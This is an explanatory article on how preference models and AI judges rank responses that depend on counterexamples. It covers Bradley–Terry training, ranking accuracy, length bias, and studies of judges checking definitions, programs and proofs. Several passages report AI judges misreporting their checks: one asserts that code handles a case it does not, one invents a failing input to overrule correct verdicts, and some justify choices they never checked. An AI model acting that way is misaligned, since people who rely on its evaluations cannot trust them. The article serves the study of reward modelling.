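# Preference models and counterexamples: why they misrank them, and how training pairs are built

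## Claims, counterexamples and how a preference model ranks two responses

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or program has marked one as better. Researchers often call it a reward model because it is mainly used to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a chatbot until its responses score well. Developers also use preference models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate responses. Errors in the score affect all of these uses. If a wrong response outscores a right one, the chatbot learns to write the wrong one during RLHF, or the user receives it when the score is used to pick among candidates.

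The misranking discussed here occurs when the prompt contains a general claim and the correct ranking depends on whether a response gives a working counterexample to it. One valid counterexample disproves a general claim, so counterexamples are among the easiest ways to show that something is false. They are also easy to imitate, since a response can name a case and confidently write "therefore" even when the case doesn't refute the claim. No published study appears to have trained a preference model only on pairs whose ranking depends on a counterexample. The existing evidence comes from related tasks, such as rated critiques, mathematical disproofs and pairs of responses that differ in one feature.

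### What counts as a counterexample

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give a definition that fits most uses of the word. A claim has a set of conditions $H$ and a proposition $P$, and it is true when every $x$ that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

$$H(x) \Rightarrow P(x)$$

A counterexample is an $x^*$ for which $H(x^*)$ is true and $P(x^*)$ is false. The definition comes from work on REFUTE, a benchmark of faulty computer programs, but it isn't specific to programs.

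The platypus is a counterexample to the claim that every mammal gives birth to live young, because it is a mammal and lays eggs. A crocodile also lays eggs, but it is not a mammal, so $H$ is false and the claim does not cover it. A dolphin is an unusual mammal, which may be why it comes to mind, but it bears live young, so $P$ is true and the dolphin agrees with the claim. The crocodile and the dolphin are spurious counterexamples, and they show the only two ways a proposed counterexample can fail. A case can also fail in both ways at once, as a goldfish would if it bore live young.

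The same thing happens in mathematics, where the failures are harder to see. For example, the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every integer $n \ge 0$ holds for a long run of small values and then fails.

- $n = 40$ gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The condition holds, the proposition is false, and the claim falls.
- $n = 39$ gives 1601, which is prime. This case agrees with the claim.
- $n = -41$ gives 1681 again, and 1681 is still not prime, but the claim says nothing about negative numbers.

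The last of these has correct arithmetic on every line. Its only fault is a minus sign that puts the case outside the claim's conditions.

Checking a counterexample therefore starts with reading the claim, since the platypus doesn't refute a claim about most mammals. A checker also can't just compare a proposed counterexample with a reference answer because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, many different counterexamples may refute one claim ($n = 41$ would have worked just as well above). Outside mathematics and programming, people may also disagree about whether $P$ is true. *The Counterexample Game* (2026), a study of conceptual analysis by language models, acknowledges that well-trained people can disagree on its task.

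### Four kinds of counterexample pair

A counterexample pair consists of two responses to the same claim, and their correct ranking depends on whether a proposed counterexample works. The response with the better label is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. These pairs come in four kinds, which the prime-number formula can illustrate.

| Kind of pair | Claim in the prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
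|---|---|---|---|
| Working against spurious counterexample | $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every integer $n \ge 0$ | False: $n = 40$ gives 1681 = 41 × 41. | False: $n = 39$ gives 1601, which is not prime. |
| Working counterexample against a defence of the false claim | The same | False: $n = 40$ gives 1681 = 41 × 41. | True: the values 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 are all prime, and the pattern continues. |
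| Working counterexample against a vague objection | The same | False: $n = 40$ gives 1681 = 41 × 41. | Doubtful: patterns in small numbers often break down later. |
| Correct defence against a spurious counterexample | $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every integer $n$ from 0 to 39 | True: working out all forty values gives a prime each time. | False: $n = 40$ gives 1681 = 41 × 41. |

A response with a valid counterexample and one with a spurious counterexample reach the same verdict in the same form, so they differ only in their arithmetic. A response that defends the false claim is easier to tell apart from the valid counterexample because it reaches the opposite verdict. This also makes pairing those two responses less informative, since a preference model that generally favours disagreement would rank them correctly without checking the arithmetic for 1681.

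The vague objection is also awkward to rank because it is correct. Patterns in small numbers do break down, and this one does. The working counterexample ranks higher because it proves that the pattern fails, while the objection only suggests that it might. Whoever labels the data has to settle on that rule beforehand.

The rejected response in the bottom row is identical to the one that wins in every other row of the table. Its arithmetic is still correct, but the claim has changed, and 40 no longer meets its conditions. The quality of a counterexample therefore depends on the claim as well as the response, so a preference model that learned to reward "names a specific number and factors it correctly" would misrank this pair.

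This is also why a training set needs true claims. If every claim in it were false, the rule "prefer the response that names a case" would correctly order every pair in which the other response is a defence or a vague objection, without any checking. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, preference data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal "but not subtle truthfulness".

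### From labelled pairs to scores

Preference data usually comes from human annotators. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes how they compare two responses to one prompt and mark which is better and by how much, for instance on the eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Almost all developers then reduce the grade to a chosen/rejected label. In domains with a clear structure, developers can build pairs automatically, for example by ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. Lambert reports that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than pairs judged for quality by people. Counterexample pairs can also be built automatically when a calculation or a program can check the case, but otherwise they need human judgement.

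A preference model is typically a language model with one extra layer on top. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the same course that this layer takes the network's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) and turns it into a single number. The model processes each response separately, together with the prompt, so it cannot compare the two responses and focus on where they differ. Only the training loss compares the two scores.

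The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any real number, positive or negative, which is the sort of output a neural network produces. For a chosen and a rejected response this gives

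$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training looks for parameters that make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average of the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

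$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

Suppose a preference model gives the response with $n = 40$ a score of 1.2 and the response with $n = 39$ a score of 1.7. The chosen response has the lower score, so the pair is misranked. The difference is 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, the model's probability for the correct order is $\sigma(-0.5)$ = 0.378, and the loss is −log 0.378 = 0.974. The probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.693 if the scores were equal, or 0.622 and 0.474 if they were swapped. Training follows the gradient of this loss, which tends to move the scores towards the correct order.

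The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 101.7 would give the same results as 1.2 and 1.7, so a score of 1.7 means nothing on its own and does not show that a counterexample works. Bradley–Terry is also slightly mismatched to counterexamples, because it describes choices that could have gone either way, as with two decent poems, whereas a counterexample to a precise claim either works or does not. No finite gap brings the probability to 1 (a gap of 5 gives 0.993), so widening the gap lowers the loss throughout training. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems right.

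### Ranking accuracy

The usual yardstick is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for preference models, write it as

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of test pairs, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected responses, $R$ the score, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A tie counts as an error. Random scores get 50%, the baseline that *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used of the early benchmarks, also states. Not every benchmark uses pairs: Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set one correct response against three incorrect ones, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. A figure of 60% is a poor result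 on the first kind of test and a respectable one on the second.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "ranking accuracy", but for how often a chatbot gives the chosen text at least as high a probability as the rejected text. Most of the chatbots tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. These scores do not measure preference models, so comparing them with a preference model's ranking accuracy would be meaningless.

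Ranking accuracy measures whether a preference model scores the better response higher, but not by how much. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. One response correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Another replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false. The preference model they tested scored the correct response 4.48 and the false one 4.47. This counts as a correct ranking, but under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.01 gives the correct response a 0.5025 probability of being preferred, barely above chance. A longer version of the false response scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

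### Why one small detail is hard

Much preference data is nothing like the Schrödinger example. Liu and colleagues note that benchmark builders often take the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker one, to save money. These responses differ throughout in vocabulary, organisation and length as well as correctness, so a preference model has many cues that all favour the same response.

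A response with a working counterexample and one with a spurious counterexample may differ in only one detail. Changing 40 to 39 and adjusting the result reverses the label but leaves nearly all of the text the same. Features the responses share, such as tone, layout and a correct explanation of what a prime number is, raise or lower both scores together, so they don't affect the ranking.

Counterexample pairs are in one respect harder to rank than the cat example. Stored knowledge is enough to recognize that "entanglement" is wrong, and a model that has seen enough physics may associate the right word with the thought experiment. But few people remember whether 1601 is prime, and the rest have to check by trying the twelve primes up to 37. For the claim restricted to values from 0 to 39, even a correct calculation doesn't help unless the model also relates it to the wording of the prompt.

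### Models that score and judges that write

A judge is a language model that rates or compares responses by generating text, usually an explanation followed by a verdict such as "A" or "B". Papers often call it a generative reward model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides these models into those that derive a number from the probabilities of particular tokens and those that write feedback, but the two groups overlap. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, describes a method in which the judge first writes an explanation, and the score is the log probability of its verdict token.

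A judge has two advantages on counterexample pairs, at least in theory. It can read both responses together, so it can find the one place where they differ. It can also write out the calculation step by step, whereas a preference model with a single output has to do any checking in one pass over the text. But according to *RLBFF* (2025), which trained both kinds, a judge that reasons step by step is roughly a hundred times slower in training and in use than a model with a single score, which needs about as much computation as generating one token.

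Whether judges rank better than scoring models depends on the material. In mid-2025 results from Malik and colleagues, a scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had the best average at 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. But on the mathematics questions, Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge for cases where a preference "may hinge on only a few response-specific differences". The judge lists the differences between two responses, picks out the material ones, turns those into criteria and applies them to both responses before giving a verdict. Its larger version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench against 67.7% for ArmoRM, a scoring model, but ArmoRM led on RewardBench by 90.4% to 86.1%. The comparison left out Skywork-Reward-V2, so it is weak evidence of how judges fare against the strongest scoring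 models. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, the best scoring model in the comparison got 71.4% and the best judge, JudgeLRM, got 86.4%. Both sets of results suggest that written reasoning helps in mathematics, the category closest to checking counterexamples, though they concern solutions to problems rather than cases against a claim.

A judge's written explanation doesn't prove that it checked anything. When Chen and colleagues rewarded their judge for correct verdicts alone, the rate of correct verdicts without the right supporting evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. When they also rewarded it for naming the right differences, the rate fell to 5.1%. A language model wrote the reference evidence, so these percentages are approximate, but the direction is clear enough. A judge may prefer the response with $n = 40$ because it is tidier and then justify the choice with an argument about primes.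 Ranking accuracy would not distinguish this judge from one that had checked the counterexample.

### Counterexamples, counterfactual pairs and failure examples

The terms "counterexample", "counterfactual pair" and "counterfactual example" are easy to confuse. A counterexample is a case that refutes a claim, whether or not a model scores it. A counterfactual pair is two versions of a response that differ in one deliberately changed feature, such as the same text with and without bullet points. Researchers use these pairs to measure how much that feature alone changes the score. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses "counterfactual example" more strictly, for a minimal edit to an input that changes a model's prediction. The edit in a counterfactual pair, as defined here, need not change the score, because a lack of change is also a finding.

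A pair can be both a counterfactual pair and a counterexample pair. Changing 40 to 39 in a response about the prime formula produces both, because the changed feature decides which response is correct. Adding bullet points produces only a counterfactual pair.

A failure example is a response that a particular preference model scores wrongly, like the one with $n = 39$ that received 1.7 when the correct response received 1.2. Some papers also call these counterexamples, which is reasonable because each one refutes the claim that the model ranks every pair correctly. But a failure example is specific to one model at one stage of its training. It stops being a failure example if further training puts the two scores in the right order, whereas 40 is always a counterexample to the claim about primes.

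## How well language models tell working counterexamples from spurious ones

The closest published test of this ability comes from philosophy. In *The Counterexample Game*, the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald had language models write counterexamples to definitions, then compared one model's verdicts on them with those of five people. That model was a judge assessing one counterexample at a time, not a preference model, so the study measures whether a strong language model recognises a working counterexample. The implications for ranking have to be calculated separately.

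### The loop of definition, counterexample and repair

Each game starts from a simple definition that Drucker wrote, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One instance of a model describes a concrete scenario that the definition gets wrong. Another instance revises the definition to handle the scenario, and the cycle repeats. The reviser is told not to switch concepts, trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions. The games covered 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played itself for ten rounds at a time, 1,200 cycles in all. In a second set of games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds.

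A definition makes two claims at once. "A game is an activity done for fun" implies that every game is done for fun, and also that everything done for fun is a game. A case against either claim sinks the definition, so the study has two labels for working counterexamples and two for failures:

- **Valid (false positive):** the scenario isn't an instance of the concept, but the definition includes it. The definition is too broad.
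- **Valid (false negative):** the scenario is an instance, but the definition leaves it out. The definition is too narrow.
- **Invalid (handled):** the definition classifies the scenario correctly.
- **Invalid (unclear):** the scenario is confusing or unrealistic, or doesn't engage with the definition.

Both authors and three philosophy graduate students labelled 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of Opus's games against itself. They saw the items in shuffled order without the round numbers, and also rated the importance of each from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (a fundamental flaw). Opus labelled the same 60, and may have been more generous with them than with another model's counterexamples because they were its own.

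### Poker, neighbours and make-believe

One counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun" described a stressed professional poker player who gets no enjoyment from playing. All five people and Opus accepted it. Like the example of the platypus that lays eggs, it is easy to check on both counts, because poker is clearly a game and this player clearly isn't having fun.

A definition of *neighbour* required "close proximity", and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The people and Opus all rejected the counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside, so the definition already covers this neighbour, much as the dolphin fits the claim about mammals. A judge that used a fixed idea of closeness, rather than letting it vary with the setting, would have accepted the counterexample.

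The third counterexample, offered against a later definition of *game*, was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't consider make-believe without rules a game, which makes it a crocodile, a case outside the concept being defined. The fifth thought it plausible to call it a game. Opus accepted the counterexample and wrote that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage all treat make-believe as a game. The appeal to game theorists is odd, since a game in their sense consists of players, permitted moves and payoffs. Ordinary usage is a better argument, but the five people disagreed about it. No calculation can settle the disagreement, so a label here records a majority opinion about what the word *game* covers.

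People also disagreed about what a definition meant. One definition said that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again". Three raters accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition handled it. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong.

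### How often Opus and the raters agreed

On average, the five people accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing each person's verdicts with Opus's on all 60 items gives 300 comparisons, with 108 disagreements. In 96 of these, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, and in the other 12 the person accepted one that Opus rejected.

| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects | Total |
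|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Person rejects | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

If the human judgements are right, Opus recognises 84 of 96 working counterexamples (88%) but also accepts 47% of the spurious ones.

Drucker and Mahowald measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

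Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the chance rate, and 1 means perfect agreement. Opus agreed with the majority of the people on 68% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.59). Two of the people agreed on 78% of items but had a kappa of only 0.34. Their kappa was lower because both rejected most items, so they would often have agreed by chance. Solving the formula for $p_e$ gives a chance rate of about 67% for those two people and about 45% for Opus and the majority.

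Across all ten pairs of people, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus's kappa of 0.42 against the majority vote is higher partly because a majority vote evens out individual differences. Against single people, Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This agreement is weak, which limits what a single label can show. The 96-to-12 split is harder to attribute to noise, because random disagreement would not lean so far in one direction.

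### Better definitions attract worse counterexamples

Opus judged 69% of its own counterexamples valid when they attacked the original definition. The share fell to between 42% and 50% over the next two rounds, and to between 17% and 30% by the second half of the game. In the 50-round games with mixed models, it fell from 48% to 9%. The models found the easy flaws first and kept producing counterexamples after they had run out of good ones. Showing them every earlier counterexample and repair made almost no difference. In Opus's games against itself, 35% of counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it.

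Spurious counterexamples also harmed the repairs. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of its accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. Some of the added words must have been meant to fix flaws that weren't there.

Drucker and Mahowald treat Opus's validity rates as upper bounds because it accepts counterexamples much more often than people do. Its 47% acceptance rate for spurious counterexamples can't be constant, since by the later rounds it accepted at most 30% of all counterexamples and so must have rejected most of the spurious ones. The 47% comes from early counterexamples to short definitions, and the rate could be quite different for other material.

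### Endorsing wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Opus's mistakes in the game make it too hard on definitions, whereas judges of answers are more often too lenient. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked a weaker model to mark a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. They used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require an exact output grid. The programming problems are closely related to counterexamples because a submitted program amounts to the claim that it gives the right output for every valid input, and one failing input refutes that claim.

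The judge saw the answer alone, with the stronger model's arguments for it, or with a critic's opening verdict. The critic was another instance of the stronger model and could agree or disagree. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of all tasks on which the judge endorsed a wrong answer, and the number after it is the percentage on which it rejected a right one.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Answer alone | With a defence | With a critic's opening |
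|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 |

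Most judges endorsed wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones, even though wrong answers were in the minority. About 26% of the programs by Qwen3.5-122B were wrong, so the 17.0% in the top row means its judge endorsed roughly 65% of the wrong programs. The critic's opening reduced that share to about 30% without increasing wrongful rejections.

Opus 4.5, which is also the judge in the Counterexample Game, is an exception. On its own, it wrongly rejected about a third of the correct answers, or 21.0% of all answers. When it read the other model's defence, it wrongly rejected almost none, but its wrongful endorsements rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. In the game, Opus read an argument against each definition and none for it, and it sided with the objection too often. Opus may favour whichever side has presented an argument, which would explain both results, but the tasks are too different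 to establish this. Such a bias would matter for preference models, because they score each response separately and so always read only one side.

### When a critic's counterexample helps

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in the top three rows of the table and made no reliable difference in the bottom two. Elasky and colleagues measure the improvement in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. In the top three rows, the judge's macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher after a full debate with a critic than after a defence alone, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain on code to 7.3 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening, and further rounds of rebuttal hardly changed the verdicts.

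Success required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the other cases with a critic, it reported the objection as an opinion. Claude Opus classified the transcripts and no person verified its labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling error is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

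In one transcript, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The judge, working alone, ran the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic objected that the total for $n$ nodes can't be lower than $2n - 1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. With that hint, the judge built its own test with three nodes and a total of 3. The program wrongly accepted this input, since the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5.

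In another transcript, the judge rejected a working counterexample. The critic pointed out that a program failed for $n = 0$, where the correct output is 1. The judge replied that the code handled $n = 0$ separately and approved the program with 99% confidence, but the code contained no such case. The critic also made a mistake, writing that the program would print 0 when it prints 4. The program still fails on that input, so the counterexample works even though part of its explanation is false. Anyone labelling pairs needs a rule for such responses.

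In the third kind of failure, the judge makes up a counterexample. In one case, the proposer and the critic both correctly called a program sound, but the judge overruled them, describing how a particular line would corrupt a list. The line just above it prevents this. The judge's instructions required it to check independently and find a concrete failing input before marking anything wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspected that this encouraged it to invent one. When they removed those instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 on answers alone rose from 0.661 to 0.746. The gpt-oss judge's score fell from 0.792 to 0.723, perhaps partly because its verdicts were more often malformed. Telling a judge to look for counterexamples is evidently not a safe way to make it less lenient.

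Critics also invent objections. Depending on the model, between 15% and 33% of their objections on the programming problems were to correct programs, compared with 3% to 8% on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what code does can easily seem plausible to a reader who isn't running it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

### Proofs, conjectures and the newest models

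A much larger comparison with human experts supports the same conclusion. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 mathematicians and computer scientists graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 university-level problems, and seven model judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% overall, and 74.8% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

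The bias varied by subject. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a solution often has to construct some object, and DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts let routine steps pass. The judges were grading proofs rather than counterexamples, but a spurious counterexample fails like a flawed proof, through one bad step in a plausible argument. Outside mathematics, *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, found three wrongful acceptances for every wrongful rejection, and about two for the strongest judges. This ratio also depends on how many failures the test contains.

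All of these judges are older than the current frontier models. The most recent evidence, from October 2026, covers newer ones. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed whatever remained unresolved to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples. A fresh instance of the same model checked each resolution, whether a proof or a counterexample, and approved 80% to 85% of those from the first two models and all of those from Astra. No expert confirmed the results, and a checker may miss the same errors as the solver, so these figures don't show whether newer models are better judges.

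The study shows that a counterexample can be correct and still miss the point. Some of the proposals were almost trivial: the trivial group, a cycle of five vertices, and a graph with a single vertex that the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". The instructions had asked for a reading "in the spirit that the authors intended". In a separate review, models judged that many of the approved counterexamples exploited a loose formulation, such as one that left out a hypothesis the authors had probably taken for granted. Whether $H(x^*)$ holds then depends on whether $H$ means the conditions as written or as intended. Instances of the same models gave both the approvals and the doubts, but in response to different questions, so a judge's verdict on such a case may depend on the question in its prompt.

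### From accepting to ranking

A judge that accepts too many spurious counterexamples may still rank them below working ones. If a working counterexample scores 2.0 and a spurious one 1.2, a judge that accepts everything above 1.0 accepts both but still ranks the working one higher. It misranks the pair only if the spurious counterexample scores at least as high as the working one.

The published rates put limits on how often that happens. The table pairs every correct item in a test with every incorrect one and shows how often the judge accepted only the correct item, treated both alike, or accepted only the incorrect item. It covers Opus on definitions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge on programs, and DeepSeek-V3 on the proofs of Gonzalez and colleagues. The percentages are calculated from published figures, since none of the studies ran a ranking test.

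| Judge and material | Right order | Same verdict | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, counterexamples to definitions | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs alone | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs with a critic's opening | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, university proofs | 53% | 42% | 5% |

Outright reversals are rare. The large middle column counts the combinations that yes-or-no verdicts leave unordered. A preference model gives finely graded scores, so it would have to put those items in some order. Opus's row would imply a ranking accuracy of 94% if the scores ordered all of these combinations correctly, and 46% if they ordered none correctly. Opus's accepting twice as many counterexamples as people do is therefore compatible with ranking that is nearly perfect or worse than chance. Opus's importance scores correlated at 0.59 with the people's, which gives a little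 reason for optimism, but importance is not validity. The combinations also mix items from different problems, and the nearly identical responses of a counterexample pair are probably harder to separate.

A realistic overall acceptance rate also doesn't guarantee good ranking. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate, but it accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones.

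Leniency can cause misranking when it favours only one of the two responses. Suppose a preference model scores correct responses 2.0 and incorrect ones 0.5, then adds 2.0 to any response that presents a counterexample. A working counterexample still beats a spurious one, by 4.0 to 2.5, because both get the bonus. It also beats a defence of the false claim, by 4.0 to 0.5. But when the claim is true, the model misranks the pair, because the spurious counterexample scores 2.5 and the correct defence scores 2.0.

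If preference models share the tendency that Opus showed with definitions, they are most likely to misrank pairs in which a spurious counterexample is set against a correct defence. The judges in the debate study tended to endorse a wrong answer once they had read an argument for it, and a preference model with that tendency would tend to misrank pairs in which a working counterexample is set against a confident defence of a false claim. When a working counterexample is paired with a spurious one, the ranking depends on whether the model detects the faulty step and on other differences between the two texts, such as length or tone.

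## How surface features outweigh the decisive detail

Differences in length and tone can decide a ranking because preference models learn from data in which these features often accompany quality. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so length can predict annotators' choices fairly well across a large training set. Length is also much easier to detect than an arithmetic mistake. A preference model that rewards length will rank many pairs correctly without checking the content, but it will misrank pairs in which the shorter response is correct. This can easily happen with counterexample pairs, since a working counterexample may fit on one line while a confident defence of a false claim runs to several paragraphs.

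### From an imbalance to a bonus

Suppose that in every training pair one response is 100 words longer than the other, and that annotators chose the longer one 69% of the time. If a preference model could detect nothing except length, it would reach the lowest Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer response higher by a gap $g$ with $\sigma(g) = 0.69$. That gap is the log-odds of the annotators' choice:

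$$g = \log\frac{0.69}{0.31} = 0.80$$

In effect, the model has learned to add 0.8 points per 100 words. It would learn the same bonus if annotators cared only about useful information and longer responses happened to contain more of it, because the labels don't record why annotators chose a response. The bonus then applies to padding too.

The claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime is false. One response refutes it with $n = 40$ in 20 words, and the other defends it in 220 words with a list of early prime values. Suppose the preference model gives 1.2 points for correctness and adds the length bonus.

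| | Counterexample, 20 words | Defence, 220 words |
|---|---|---|
| Points for correctness | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Points for length | 0.16 | 1.76 |
| Score | 1.36 | 1.76 |

The counterexample scores 0.40 points lower than the defence, and the model gives it a 0.40 probability of being the better response. Without the length bonus, it would score 1.2 points higher, with a probability of 0.77. The ranking reverses once the defence is more than 150 words longer, because 150 extra words add 1.2 points.

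A neural network doesn't add up separate bonuses like this, and the value of extra words probably levels off in long responses. But a model can evidently give a response substantial credit for being correct and still rank it below the wrong one. The evidence that surface features have this much influence comes from ordinary chat, mathematics and programming. None of the studies isolates counterexamples, so it is unknown how often a surface feature would reverse the ranking of a counterexample pair.

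### Five features, changed one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five surface features that are common in text from language models:

- length, where extra words add little
- structure, meaning numbered or bulleted lists
- jargon that the question doesn't call for
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad statements in place of a few specific ones

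Vagueness is the surface feature most relevant to counterexamples. A response with a warning that patterns in small numbers often break down is vaguer than one with the counterexample $n = 40$, and harder to prove wrong.

Ordinary long responses tend to contain more lists and information than short ones, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o create counterfactual pairs by rewriting a response to add one feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. The preference model scored the two rewrites. The researchers left the original out of the comparison because GPT-4o might polish the phrasing whenever it rewrites something, and any polish would then affect both versions.

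The examples do not perfectly isolate individual features. In one, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, which adds facts and jargon as well as words.

Each feature was tested with 100 pairs. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The questions for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and those for vagueness were about language processing research. Three people judged each pair.

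Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the people preferred the version with more of it and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\right|$$

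Skew is how often the model favours the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The model's skew should match the human skew, which may be far from 50% because people have good reasons to like some lists. But a model can match the human skew and still be miscalibrated. If it picks the flattering version in only the first five of ten pairs and most people pick it in only the last five, both skews are 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

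### What the models favoured

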